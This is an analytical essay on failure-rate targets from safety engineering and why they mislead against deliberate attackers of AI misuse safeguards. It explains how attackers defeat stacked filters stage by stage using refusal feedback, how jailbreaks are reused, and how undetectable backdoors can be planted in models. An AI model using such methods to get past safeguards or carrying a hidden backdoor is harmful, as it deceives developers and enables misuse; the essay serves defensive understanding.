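# Failure probability targets and deliberate attackers: what can be claimed about AI misuse safeguards

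## What a failure rate target means and where it works

Safety engineers set numerical limits on how often a machine may fail dangerously, then collect evidence that the machine stays within them. Train brakes, reactor shutdown systems and flight computers all have such limits. AI companies have a problem that looks similar. They worry that their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they add safeguards to keep that help from people who would misuse it. Safeguards sometimes fail, so one might ask for the same kind of limit, such as no more than one dangerous failure in a given number of requests or hours.

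The problem is that an attacker can cause failures deliberately. A brake fails because a seal has worn through, or because an unusual mix of speed, temperature and load that nobody chose triggers a flaw in the control software. A filter that screens requests to an AI model can also miss one by accident, but the misses that matter most come from someone searching for them. That person rewords a refused request, looks at the response and tries again. One success may be enough, and the same trick may work again.

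### Failures per hour and failures per demand

A failure rate is how often a system fails under a stated pattern of use. For equipment that runs all the time, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. For equipment that sits idle until something else goes wrong, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the share of occasions when the equipment is needed but fails to respond. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a reactor's emergency shutdown system as an example of equipment to judge per demand. It also notes that trouble with flight controls is most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe the danger better than a rate per hour. For an AI filter, the natural measure is failures per harmful request.

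The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety equipment in all industries, sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). An engineer estimates the risk of a hazard without protection, compares it with the tolerable risk, and picks the SIL needed to reduce the first to the second. Each step up cuts the risk by roughly another factor of ten.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (function needed once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often, or continuously) |
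|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In years, the right-hand band for SIL 4 means one dangerous failure in something like 11,000 to 114,000 years of running.

Aviation is at the strict end of that band. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a non-binding guidance document, each such condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This average is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the operating life of every aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

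The limit of one in a billion flight hours applies to each failure condition separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains it as a target of fewer than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours, divided equally among failure conditions, assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 that could cause an accident. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a single system with that failure rate has about a 10% chance of ever failing catastrophically in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life. Since an aircraft carries many such systems, they do not think the requirement unreasonable.

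The FAA does not rest its case on the calculation alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the numbers supplement engineering judgment.

### What the figures assume

The assumptions behind these figures are easiest to see in software. Software does not wear out, and a flaw is present from the first day until somebody removes it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that a program can still have a failure rate because the inputs it receives from outside vary randomly. Some of those inputs trigger a flaw, and the resulting failures follow a pattern that probability theory can describe.

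A failure rate depends on both the program and the inputs it receives. Engineers call the distribution of inputs in ordinary use the operational profile, and they have to draw the cases for a reliability test from it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

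The inputs must also occur independently of the software's flaws. Storms and heavy traffic sometimes produce strange inputs, but not because the software handles them badly. If the inputs that trigger the flaws make up one in a million of those that occur in use, the system fails about once in a million uses, but only as long as nothing steers inputs toward the flaws.

The future product and its use must also resemble what was tested. Even a repair can break this condition. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix may introduce a fault of any size, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

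The FAA drops numerical probability requirements where it cannot describe the circumstances well enough. It exempts emergency lighting and some escape equipment because evacuations vary too much to estimate how likely each scenario is, and it accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers numerical estimates of mistakes by crews and mechanics not currently feasible, even though these people are trying to get things right. Its definition of an external event includes lightning, icing and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, which the industry handles through separate security standards.

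### How much testing a target needs

Suppose that all the assumptions hold. A tester draws *n* cases from the operational profile, runs them, and sees no failure. If the true probability of failure per case is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make the clean run a remarkable piece of luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the luck would be exactly one in twenty:

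(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a filter catches all of 3,000 harmful requests drawn at random from those that users actually send, the test alone shows only that, with 95% confidence, the filter's miss rate on such requests is below about 1 in 1,000.

Greater confidence requires more tests. At 99% the 3 becomes 4.61, so a one-in-a-million claim needs 4.61 million tests without a failure, as Ashmore (2014) calculates in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. This is feasible for small programs. Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, had a setup that ran 320 test cases a second on one processor core, which would finish 4.61 million cases in about four hours. Some programs accept so few different inputs that a tester can try every one. If the program gives the right answer each time, the operational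 profile no longer matters, because no one can find an input that makes it fail.

Targets per hour are much harder to confirm by testing. The same reasoning gives a test time of 3 divided by the target rate, so a claim of one failure per billion hours needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need about 340 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

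### Out of reach even without an attacker

In 1993 both pairs of researchers asked whether some cleverer method could get around this arithmetic. Neither found one.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with an opinion about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. If the tester starts with no opinion and sees no failure in *t* hours, the odds are even that the system will run another *t* hours without failing. Even odds of running a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. A tester can reach the same odds with less testing only by starting out more confident. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins.

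Butler and Finelli used a still stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a 10-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Ten thousand copies would bring this down to 114 years, but the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten. They found that testing would take only about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. This exception does not cover flight control software, for which the target was set, because that software takes in ten or more inputs every second.

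Another approach was to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove its bugs, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and waiting for the last one to appear would alone take about 340,000 years. The wait is so long because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving the ones that rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

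Redundancy looked more promising, but its benefit depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Likewise, AI developers who stack several safeguards can multiply the layers' miss rates together only if a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than others to get past the next.

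A manufacturer's good record also provides too little evidence that a new product will meet its target. If a development method has produced ten products that all met the target, and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing the target is far larger than one in a billion.

They concluded that no method existed for validating such levels in systems that rely on complex software. They accepted that a product might well meet such a target, but nobody would know until it had been used a great deal. Butler and Finelli thought engineers had to choose between lowering the requirement and giving up on experimental proof, and they liked neither option. One practical solution is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines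 of the time did this by never assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Technology has since moved some of these limits. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic message but accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The question then is whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, explaining that what a tester can claim depends on the system and the evidence about it.

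### Safeguards, jailbreaks and safety cases

AI misuse, unlike the cases above, involves someone who is trying to make the system fail. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops an AI system from giving dangerous help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, or banning accounts. A *jailbreak* is an input or technique that gets dangerous help past the safeguards, for instance a cover story or an unusual encoding of the request. A *universal jailbreak* works on most harmful requests in a domain, so whoever has it can reuse it. Developers use *red teams*, people or programs that attack the system to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Red teams pick inputs because they might work, which makes them good at finding flaws but also means that the 3/*n* bound does not apply to their results.

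A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are common for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and many people in AI safety want developers to produce one before releasing a powerful model.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that the model transfers to AI. He argues that safety engineering is mostly about managing the complexity of very complicated systems whose parts engineers understand, whereas AI systems are fairly simple assemblies of parts that nobody understands well. More importantly, he says, all the risks that AI companies want safety cases to cover involve an adversary, which could be hostile people, the AI itself or both. Some researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to adversaries, but Shlegeris considers that work experimental and thinks it is very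 unclear whether AI developers should model their approach on safety cases.

People who favour safety cases replied that a duty to show that risks are below an acceptable level would push companies into more safety research, whatever field the idea of safety cases came from. That may be true, but it does not explain what evidence could show that risks are that low. They also argued that there is no convincing safety case for powerful AI because of what alignment researchers (who work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) have not yet learned to do, and that this gap need not be permanent. Shlegeris partly agreed, saying that in theory a safety case might never need to treat the AI as an adversary. This does not apply to misuse, because better alignment research could remove the need to consider a hostile AI, but people would still try inputs to get dangerous help.

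## Why a low failure rate does not stop someone who looks for failures

A reliability tester wants to know how often a safeguard fails in ordinary use, but an attacker only needs to find one input that gets through before he runs out of time, money or accounts.

Let D(x) be the share of ordinary use that consists of the input x, so that D is the operational profile. Let F(x) be 1 if the safeguard fails on x and 0 if it holds. The failure rate is then

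*p* = Σ D(x) F(x),

which adds up the shares of all the failing inputs. The attacker can send anything in some set A, for instance any text up to the length limit. He can succeed if F(x) = 1 for at least one x in A, however small D(x) is. An input that ordinary users never send adds nothing to *p*, but it can still be in A.

A failure rate of zero in ordinary use therefore doesn't rule out a successful attack, unless that use covers every input an attacker can send. It is wiser to assume that most safeguards fail on some input and to ask how many tries an attacker will need to find it. Two safeguards with the same failure rate *p* can differ enormously in how many tries that takes.

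### Selection, learning and reuse

If a safeguard fails on one input in a million, someone who draws inputs at random from ordinary use has a chance of 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ of finding at least one failure in *n* tries. The chance reaches 50% after about 700,000 tries, which would take about 16 months at one try a minute, day and night.

An attacker can do much better by choosing which requests to send. Suppose that one request in 10,000 has some unusual phrasing, and that the safeguard misses 1% of those requests and no others. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. Someone who sends only requests with that phrasing gets through about once in 100 tries, and has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries.

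An attacker can also learn from each response. Suppose that only one of a million possible inputs works. Without hints, he needs half a million different tries for an even chance of finding it. But if each response shows him which half of the remaining possibilities contains the input he wants, he has fewer than 1,000 left after ten tries and has found it after 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

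Real refusals reveal less than that, and some reveal nothing. But even small hints greatly reduce the number of tries. If each response lets the attacker rule out a tenth of the remaining possibilities, he needs about 130 tries. If it lets him rule out only a hundredth, he needs about 1,400, which is still less than 1/300 of the half million that blind guessing takes. The number of tries depends far more on what the responses reveal than on *p*, and a defender can sometimes make them reveal less, for example by keeping some random choices secret.

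Once an attacker finds an input that gets past a safeguard, anyone who has it can reuse it, and it will work nearly every time. (It may sometimes fail because language models choose their words partly at random.) Suppose an attacker guesses blindly 700,000 times before finding such an input, then posts it online, where 1,000 people use it ten times each. Counting all the failed guesses, about one try in 71 has now succeeded against a safeguard whose tested failure rate was one in a million. A universal jailbreak is worse, since the people who copy it can each ask for something different.

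The test correctly measured the failure rate for the inputs it sampled. But that rate holds only if nothing steers inputs toward the flaws, and all three kinds of behaviour steer them there. A low failure rate still helps against people who ask once or twice and give up. It also forces someone guessing blindly to make so many attempts that the developer has a good chance of noticing. Against anyone more methodical, it is little help in predicting how long the safeguard will last.

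### Several filters in a row

Developers often stack safeguards so that a dangerous request has to get past all of them. If each of three filters misses 1% of harmful requests, multiplying the three rates gives a combined miss rate of one in a million. This is the attacker's chance of success only if the filters miss requests independently and the attacker has to beat all three at once.

The filters' failures may not be independent even without an attacker. Suppose that all three filters miss the same one in 1,000 harmful requests, perhaps because they were trained on similar examples, and that each misses another 0.9% at random. Each filter still misses 1% in total, but about one request in 1,000 now gets past all three. That is a thousand times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

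The same thing happened when Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran their separately written programs. A developer cannot easily show that filters are independent. According to Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify it either. Three filters that each have a 1% miss rate are far less reliable than that, so a developer can at least count how often they miss the same requests. But the count only covers the requests in the test, and an attacker will look for requests that are hard for all three filters.

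Even perfect independence between filters doesn't help much if the attacker can beat them one at a time. A three-dial lock has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries. Similarly, if three filters each miss one request in 100, an attacker who can tell how far each request got, and can keep what beat the first filter while he works on the second, needs about 300 tries. Guessing at all three together would take a million on average. With *k* filters that each miss a share *q*, beating them one at a time takes about *k*/*q* tries, while guessing at all of them together takes (1/*q*)ᵏ. A fourth filter would therefore multiply the tries needed for guessing by 100, but add only about 100 tries for an attacker who can work on each filter separately.

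*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that defeated layered safeguards stage by stage. Layers are still worth having. Most of those 300 tries end in a refusal, and each refusal gives the developer a chance to notice and ban the attacker. The developer can also hide which filter blocked a request. These measures help by interfering with the attacker's search, an effect that multiplying miss rates leaves out.

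### A million bugs

The examples so far had one or a few flaws. Large systems have many, and in 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, showed how much this favours the attacker.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to stop him. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation labs, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

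A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours together produce one failure per 1,000 hours. Paddy tests for about 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing and finds about 10,000 bugs, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's bug.

In the 2001 paper, Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. On Anderson's own assumptions, the figures should be 10,000 and 1%. He printed the correct figures when he reused the example in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in the 2008 edition of his textbook. The error overstated the defender's chances, so correcting it strengthens the argument.

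Anderson also overestimated the defender's chances in the long run. He wrote in 2001 that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, but at 10 million hours a year Brian would have only about a 10% chance of finding it by then. In the 2008 version, the defender considers drafting 50,000 computer science graduates, which would raise his testing to 100 million hours a year. After ten years at that rate, he would have a 63% chance of having found any particular bug. But the attacker would have about ten bugs by then, and the chance that the defender had found them all would be about 1%.

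The attacker's advantage comes from the large number of rare bugs, not from the failure rate of the whole system. The attacker needs to find only one of these bugs, while the defender has to find them all. If the product instead had a single bug that turned up once in 1,000 hours, it would fail exactly as often as before. But Brian would probably find that bug on his first morning, because he gets through more than 1,000 hours of testing every hour.

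Anderson considered two ways the defender's position might be better than this. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, or a grey market where he can trade bugs with others, but Brian's chance of having found any particular bug is still 1%. A single fix may also remove many bugs together. If 90% of the vulnerabilities are stack overflows, a type of memory error, and a new compiler traps them all, they count as one vulnerability for this purpose. Anderson added that programmers had worked on stack overflows for many years without fully solving the problem.

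The remaining defense is to make the security-critical part small enough for someone to find all its bugs. In 2008 Anderson called simplicity the key to solving this problem, and gave the example of a mail guard, a checkpoint for messages that is simple enough to verify. This approach would be hard to apply to AI misuse, because a filter that has to judge whether any possible text is dangerous is not simple enough to verify.

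### When openness helps both sides equally

Probability is still useful in security, and Anderson's own example depends on it. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) defended a probabilistic approach and found that some basic lessons from reliability modelling apply to the design of secure systems.

Anderson went further in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, using reliability growth models, which describe how a system's failure rate falls as testers find and remove its bugs. The models need only a consistent definition of a bug and enough bugs for statistics to work, so an analyst can restrict them to bugs that would let someone breach a security policy.

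Suppose that bug *i* has a probability Eᵢ of causing a failure in any one random test. The chance that it survives *t* tests is about e^(−Eᵢt), so the expected failure rate after *t* tests is

E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt).

After testing for time *t*, testers have probably found the common bugs, and the very rare ones hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from bugs whose failure rate Eᵢ is close to 1/*t*, and no single bug can contribute more than about 0.37/*t* to the expected failure rate. In a large system with bugs of many different rates, the total expected failure rate falls roughly as K/*t*, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so ten times as much testing makes the system only about ten times as reliable.

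Anderson used this to answer an old question about whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. He had first made the argument in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* in 2002. Suppose that hiding the code makes every bug λ times harder to find. For an attacker, this divides the rate at which he hits the remaining bugs by λ. But the defenders worked under the same handicap, so their *t* hours of testing were worth only *t*/λ, and they left more bugs behind. The failure rate that the attacker meets is

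(1/λ) × K/(*t*/λ) = K/*t*,

the same as for an open system. If λ is 5, a bug that used to take ten minutes to find takes nearly an hour, but 10,000 hours of testing still buys about 10,000 hours between failures.

Anderson relied on Eric Rescorla's study of bug databases for evidence that the models fit real vulnerabilities. Rescorla concluded that finding vulnerabilities uses up the supply very slowly. The data may have been biased, so the rate of discovery may not have been falling at all. The data were also consistent with vulnerabilities being independent of one another.

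Openness can help attackers and defenders equally and still leave them unequally matched. In the same paper, Anderson repeats the example of a system with a million bugs, where an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who has spent a million hours looking has a 0.1% chance of having found that bug.

The equality also depends on strong assumptions. There must be enough bugs to do statistics, the bugs must be independent and identically distributed, testers must find them at random, and the vendor must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. The factor λ must also be the same for both sides, or it will not cancel.

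Attackers most obviously break the assumption that failures are discovered at random. Anderson notes that after one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second tester may quickly find several bugs. Hostile testers are particularly effective, and evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption.

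The assumption of independence also fails. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and within a few years Anderson considered the technology largely ineffective. The long period without published attacks was poor evidence of what would happen once people started looking. It is also unsafe to assume that bugs are fixed promptly. One study Anderson cites found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them.

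In the 2008 chapter, Anderson explains why a good test record may not carry over to new conditions. Testing removes the bugs that the tests happen to hit and leaves almost all the others. He compares this to rabbits that evolved among snakes. They are alert, but many are still slow, and a fox would catch the slow ones. The failure rate that a tester measures is therefore almost useless for predicting failures in a different environment, and an attacker who chooses his own inputs creates one.

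The models can still help with security if the testers resemble the attackers and somebody fixes what the testers find. Anderson wrote in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) that one can roughly judge a new product by whether capable, motivated people have attacked it enough. He then asked how to define "enough".

### Failures that testing cannot find

Anderson's defender could find any particular bug given enough time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes failures that no feasible amount of testing would find. Someone has to create these failures deliberately by giving the model a *backdoor*, a hidden way to make it produce a chosen output.

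Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this will miss wrong decisions on rare applications. A dishonest company could exploit this by selling customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

One way to do it uses digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The dishonest company builds the public check into the model, which treats part of each application as a possible signature of the rest. The model behaves normally unless the signature is valid, in which case the hidden part takes over and approves the loan. The company can sign an application by changing details that nobody will notice,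 such as the last digits of the loan amount.

Suppose that a random application has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of carrying a valid signature. If the bank tried a billion random applications a second, it would take about 10²² years on average to find one. After a billion tests without a failure, the bank could correctly conclude that the failure rate on randomly drawn applications is probably below about three in a billion, but the company could still get any application approved whenever it liked.

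Goldwasser and colleagues prove that cleverer queries would not help the bank. They assume only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie much of cryptography. Then no efficient method without the secret key can find a single input on which the original model and the altered one differ. Seeing some signed applications doesn't help anyone produce new ones.

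An expert who read the model's code might still notice the signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the training data and every number in the model. It works on a simple type of neural network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The dishonest trainer runs the standard training method on the right data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then reverses the model's decision. Detecting the pattern would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

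Undetectable backdoors are a serious problem for certifying that a finished model is robust. Suppose a training method produced models that no small change to an input could fool. A trainer who could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method could deliver a model that he can fool by slightly changing any input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

The result concerns dishonest trainers, and it does not show that ordinary safeguards contain such flaws. An outside attacker without the key can do no more with the signature backdoor than the tester can. The danger for AI developers would come from a disloyal employee or a supplier who trained one of their filters. The harder-to-detect construction is also only a proof of concept for small networks with a single hidden layer, whereas developers usually train all of a network's layers, starting from random numbers.

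Goldwasser and colleagues looked at several defences that do not require finding the backdoor. A client could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed method, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it would take a lot of computation. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because a trainer can rebuild any network so that the usual training updates leave it unchanged. Adding random noise to inputs works if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will alter them, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to survive it.

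Some attackers have too little control over training to achieve any of this. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the secret trigger from those examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it.

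Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers, each dependent on a secret key. With an easy key, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. With a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because they tamper with the random numbers or with the model itself. Kaneko's defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which full access to the model does not by itself provide.

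## Probabilities that hold whatever the attacker does

Some probabilities remain meaningful even when an attacker can steer inputs toward a system's rare failures, as an ordinary bank card shows.

Suppose a bank draws a four-digit PIN at random and the card locks after three wrong guesses. A thief who finds the card has 3 chances in 10,000 of getting the PIN right, or 0.03%. His skill makes no difference, because all 10,000 PINs are equally likely and each wrong guess rules out only the PIN he tried. Practising on other cards would not improve his chance with this one.

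The bank created this probability itself by drawing the number at random and keeping it secret, rather than estimating it from how thieves usually behave.

### PINs that people choose

The figure no longer holds once customers choose their own PINs. A thief with three guesses does best by trying the three most likely PINs, so his chance is *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃, the sum of their probabilities. Each of these is 1 in 10,000 when the bank draws the PIN, but people choose some PINs far more often than others.

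Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson, in *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, estimated how much this helps a thief. They had no list of real banking PINs. Instead, they took the patterns they found in leaked passwords and phone unlock codes, and combined them with a survey in which 805 people described how they had picked their PIN. They estimated these chances of success:

| How the customer got the PIN | 3 guesses | 6 guesses |
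|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Chosen by the customer | 1.44% | 1.94% |
| Chosen, but the bank bans 100 common PINs | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Chosen, and the thief knows the customer's birth date | 5.52% | 8.23% |
| Chosen, with the ban, and the thief knows the birth date | 5.11% | 5.63% |

Nearly 64% of the people surveyed had a random or nearly random PIN, often because they had kept the one from their bank. A thief with unlimited guesses would find chosen PINs almost as hard to guess as random ones, but a thief with only three guesses benefits from the minority who picked 1234 or a recent year. Knowing the owner's birth date helps him even more, and 99% of the people asked about this carried a document that showed it.

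The benefit of banning common PINs is less certain than the table suggests. Bonneau and colleagues assumed that people whose first choice was banned would choose like everybody else. Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020), in *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, collected 1,220 PINs that people chose on smartphones, and studied attackers with 10, 30 or 100 guesses. Small lists of banned PINs, such as the 274 four-digit ones that iPhones disallowed, gave little or no protection. Six-digit PINs were hardly any safer than four-digit ones, and sometimes less safe, although the two extra digits would make a thief's chance 100 times smaller if people drew their PINs at random.

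### Security against every attacker with a limited budget

Cryptographers' definition of security works much like the random PIN example. A scheme is (*t*, ε)-secure if every attacker who runs for at most *t* steps breaks it with probability at most ε. The probability comes from the defender's random choice of key and any random choices the attacker makes.

The definition limits the attacker's computing power and specifies what he can see or request, for instance whether he can have messages of his own encrypted. But it assumes nothing about his strategy, so it covers every attack within those limits, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

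The definition must also state exactly what counts as a break. If it required only that the key stay secret, a scheme that ignored the key and sent every message unencrypted would pass. The usual requirement for encryption is that the attacker learns essentially nothing about the message's content from the encrypted text.

Modern ciphers often use a key of 128 random bits, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ of them has a 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸ chance of finding the right one, or about one in 280 trillion. A machine that tries 20 quadrillion keys a second would need about two years to make that many attempts. The same machine could try every 60-bit key in a minute, while a desktop computer trying 4 billion keys a second would need nine years. A bound calculated for one computing budget therefore gives no assurance against an attacker with a much larger one.

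Unlike the PIN figure, this calculation usually rests on an unproved assumption. The system that checks a PIN counts the thief's guesses, so a faster computer doesn't get him any more of them. Someone who has intercepted an encrypted message can analyse it for as long as he likes, so the bound holds only if no method is much faster than trying keys. Nobody has proved this for the ciphers in everyday use. Cryptographers often prove instead that breaking a scheme would require efficiently solving another problem, such as factoring very large numbers, which nobody is known to have done on an ordinary computer.

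The Vigenère cipher, invented in the 16th century, shows how such an assumption can fail. It shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by an amount that depends on a repeating secret word. A random 15-letter word has about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible values, far too many to search, and many people thought the cipher unbreakable. But every fifteenth letter of the message shifts by the same amount, so an attacker who has worked out the word's length can find each of its letters separately by checking which shift produces the letter frequencies of normal English. That takes at most 26 × 15 = 390 trials.

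### Noise that the defender adds

An AI classifier has to judge inputs that other people choose, so it is less obvious how a defender's random choice could protect it. Randomized smoothing is one way to do it for images. It addresses a known weakness of image classifiers, which is that an attacker can often make them mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the method can withstand. It works like this:

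1. The defender makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to each one. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. The classifier labels every noisy copy.
3. The label with the most votes becomes the answer.
4. The defender uses the winner's share of the votes to calculate a radius. No change to the picture smaller than this radius can make a different label win.

If there are only two labels, and a noisy copy gets the winning one with probability *p*, the radius is

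R = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. For *p* = 99% this is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, with a change from black to white counting as 1. An attacker with a budget of 1 could change one pixel completely, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps out of 255.

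The method works because a small change to the picture only slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. At worst, the classifier is wrong on exactly those noisy copies that the change makes more common. Even then, a change of size 1 would reduce the winning label's share from 99% to about 63%, still a majority. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds however the attacker chooses the change.

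Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and accepted at most a 0.1% chance that unlucky sampling would make them certify too large a radius. Unlike the thief's 0.03%, this figure is the chance that the certificate is wrong. If the certificate is right, no change within the radius can alter the winning label.

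On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of test photographs. For a radius of at least 3, the share fell to 12%.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the certificate shows only that the label will stay the same, not that it is right. Even a picture that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate. The guarantee also depends on how one measures change. If an attacker spreads a change of size 1 evenly over all 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 picture, each value moves by less than one brightness step. Rotating the picture slightly can change many values by much more, and usually falls outside the guarantee. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection has some value, but worry that people will mistake it for complete protection.

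This approach doesn't carry over well to requests written in ordinary language. It needs a measure of distance under which nearby inputs mean the same thing, and language has no agreed measure of this kind. A defender could count edits instead, and Cullen and colleagues mention work that does this for classifiers of sequences. But adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, and translating it into French changes nearly every word without changing the meaning. Someone seeking dangerous help can also word the request however he likes, so a guarantee about small changes to one request does little to stop him.

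### Random patrols

Guards can limit the expected harm from an attacker who knows their methods by choosing at random where to patrol. Suppose an airport has two terminals and one dog team, which stops any attack where it is present. An attack on terminal A would do 3 units of harm, and an attack on B would do 1. If the dogs always guard A, the attacker goes to B and does 1 unit of harm. If a fair coin decides each day where they go, he attacks A and does 1.5 units on average. The best plan is to guard A on a random 75% of days and B on the rest. An attack on either terminal then does 0.75 units of expected harm (0.25 × 3 at A, 0.75 × 1 at B). The attacker can't do better even if he knows these percentages, as long as he doesn't know where the dogs are that day.

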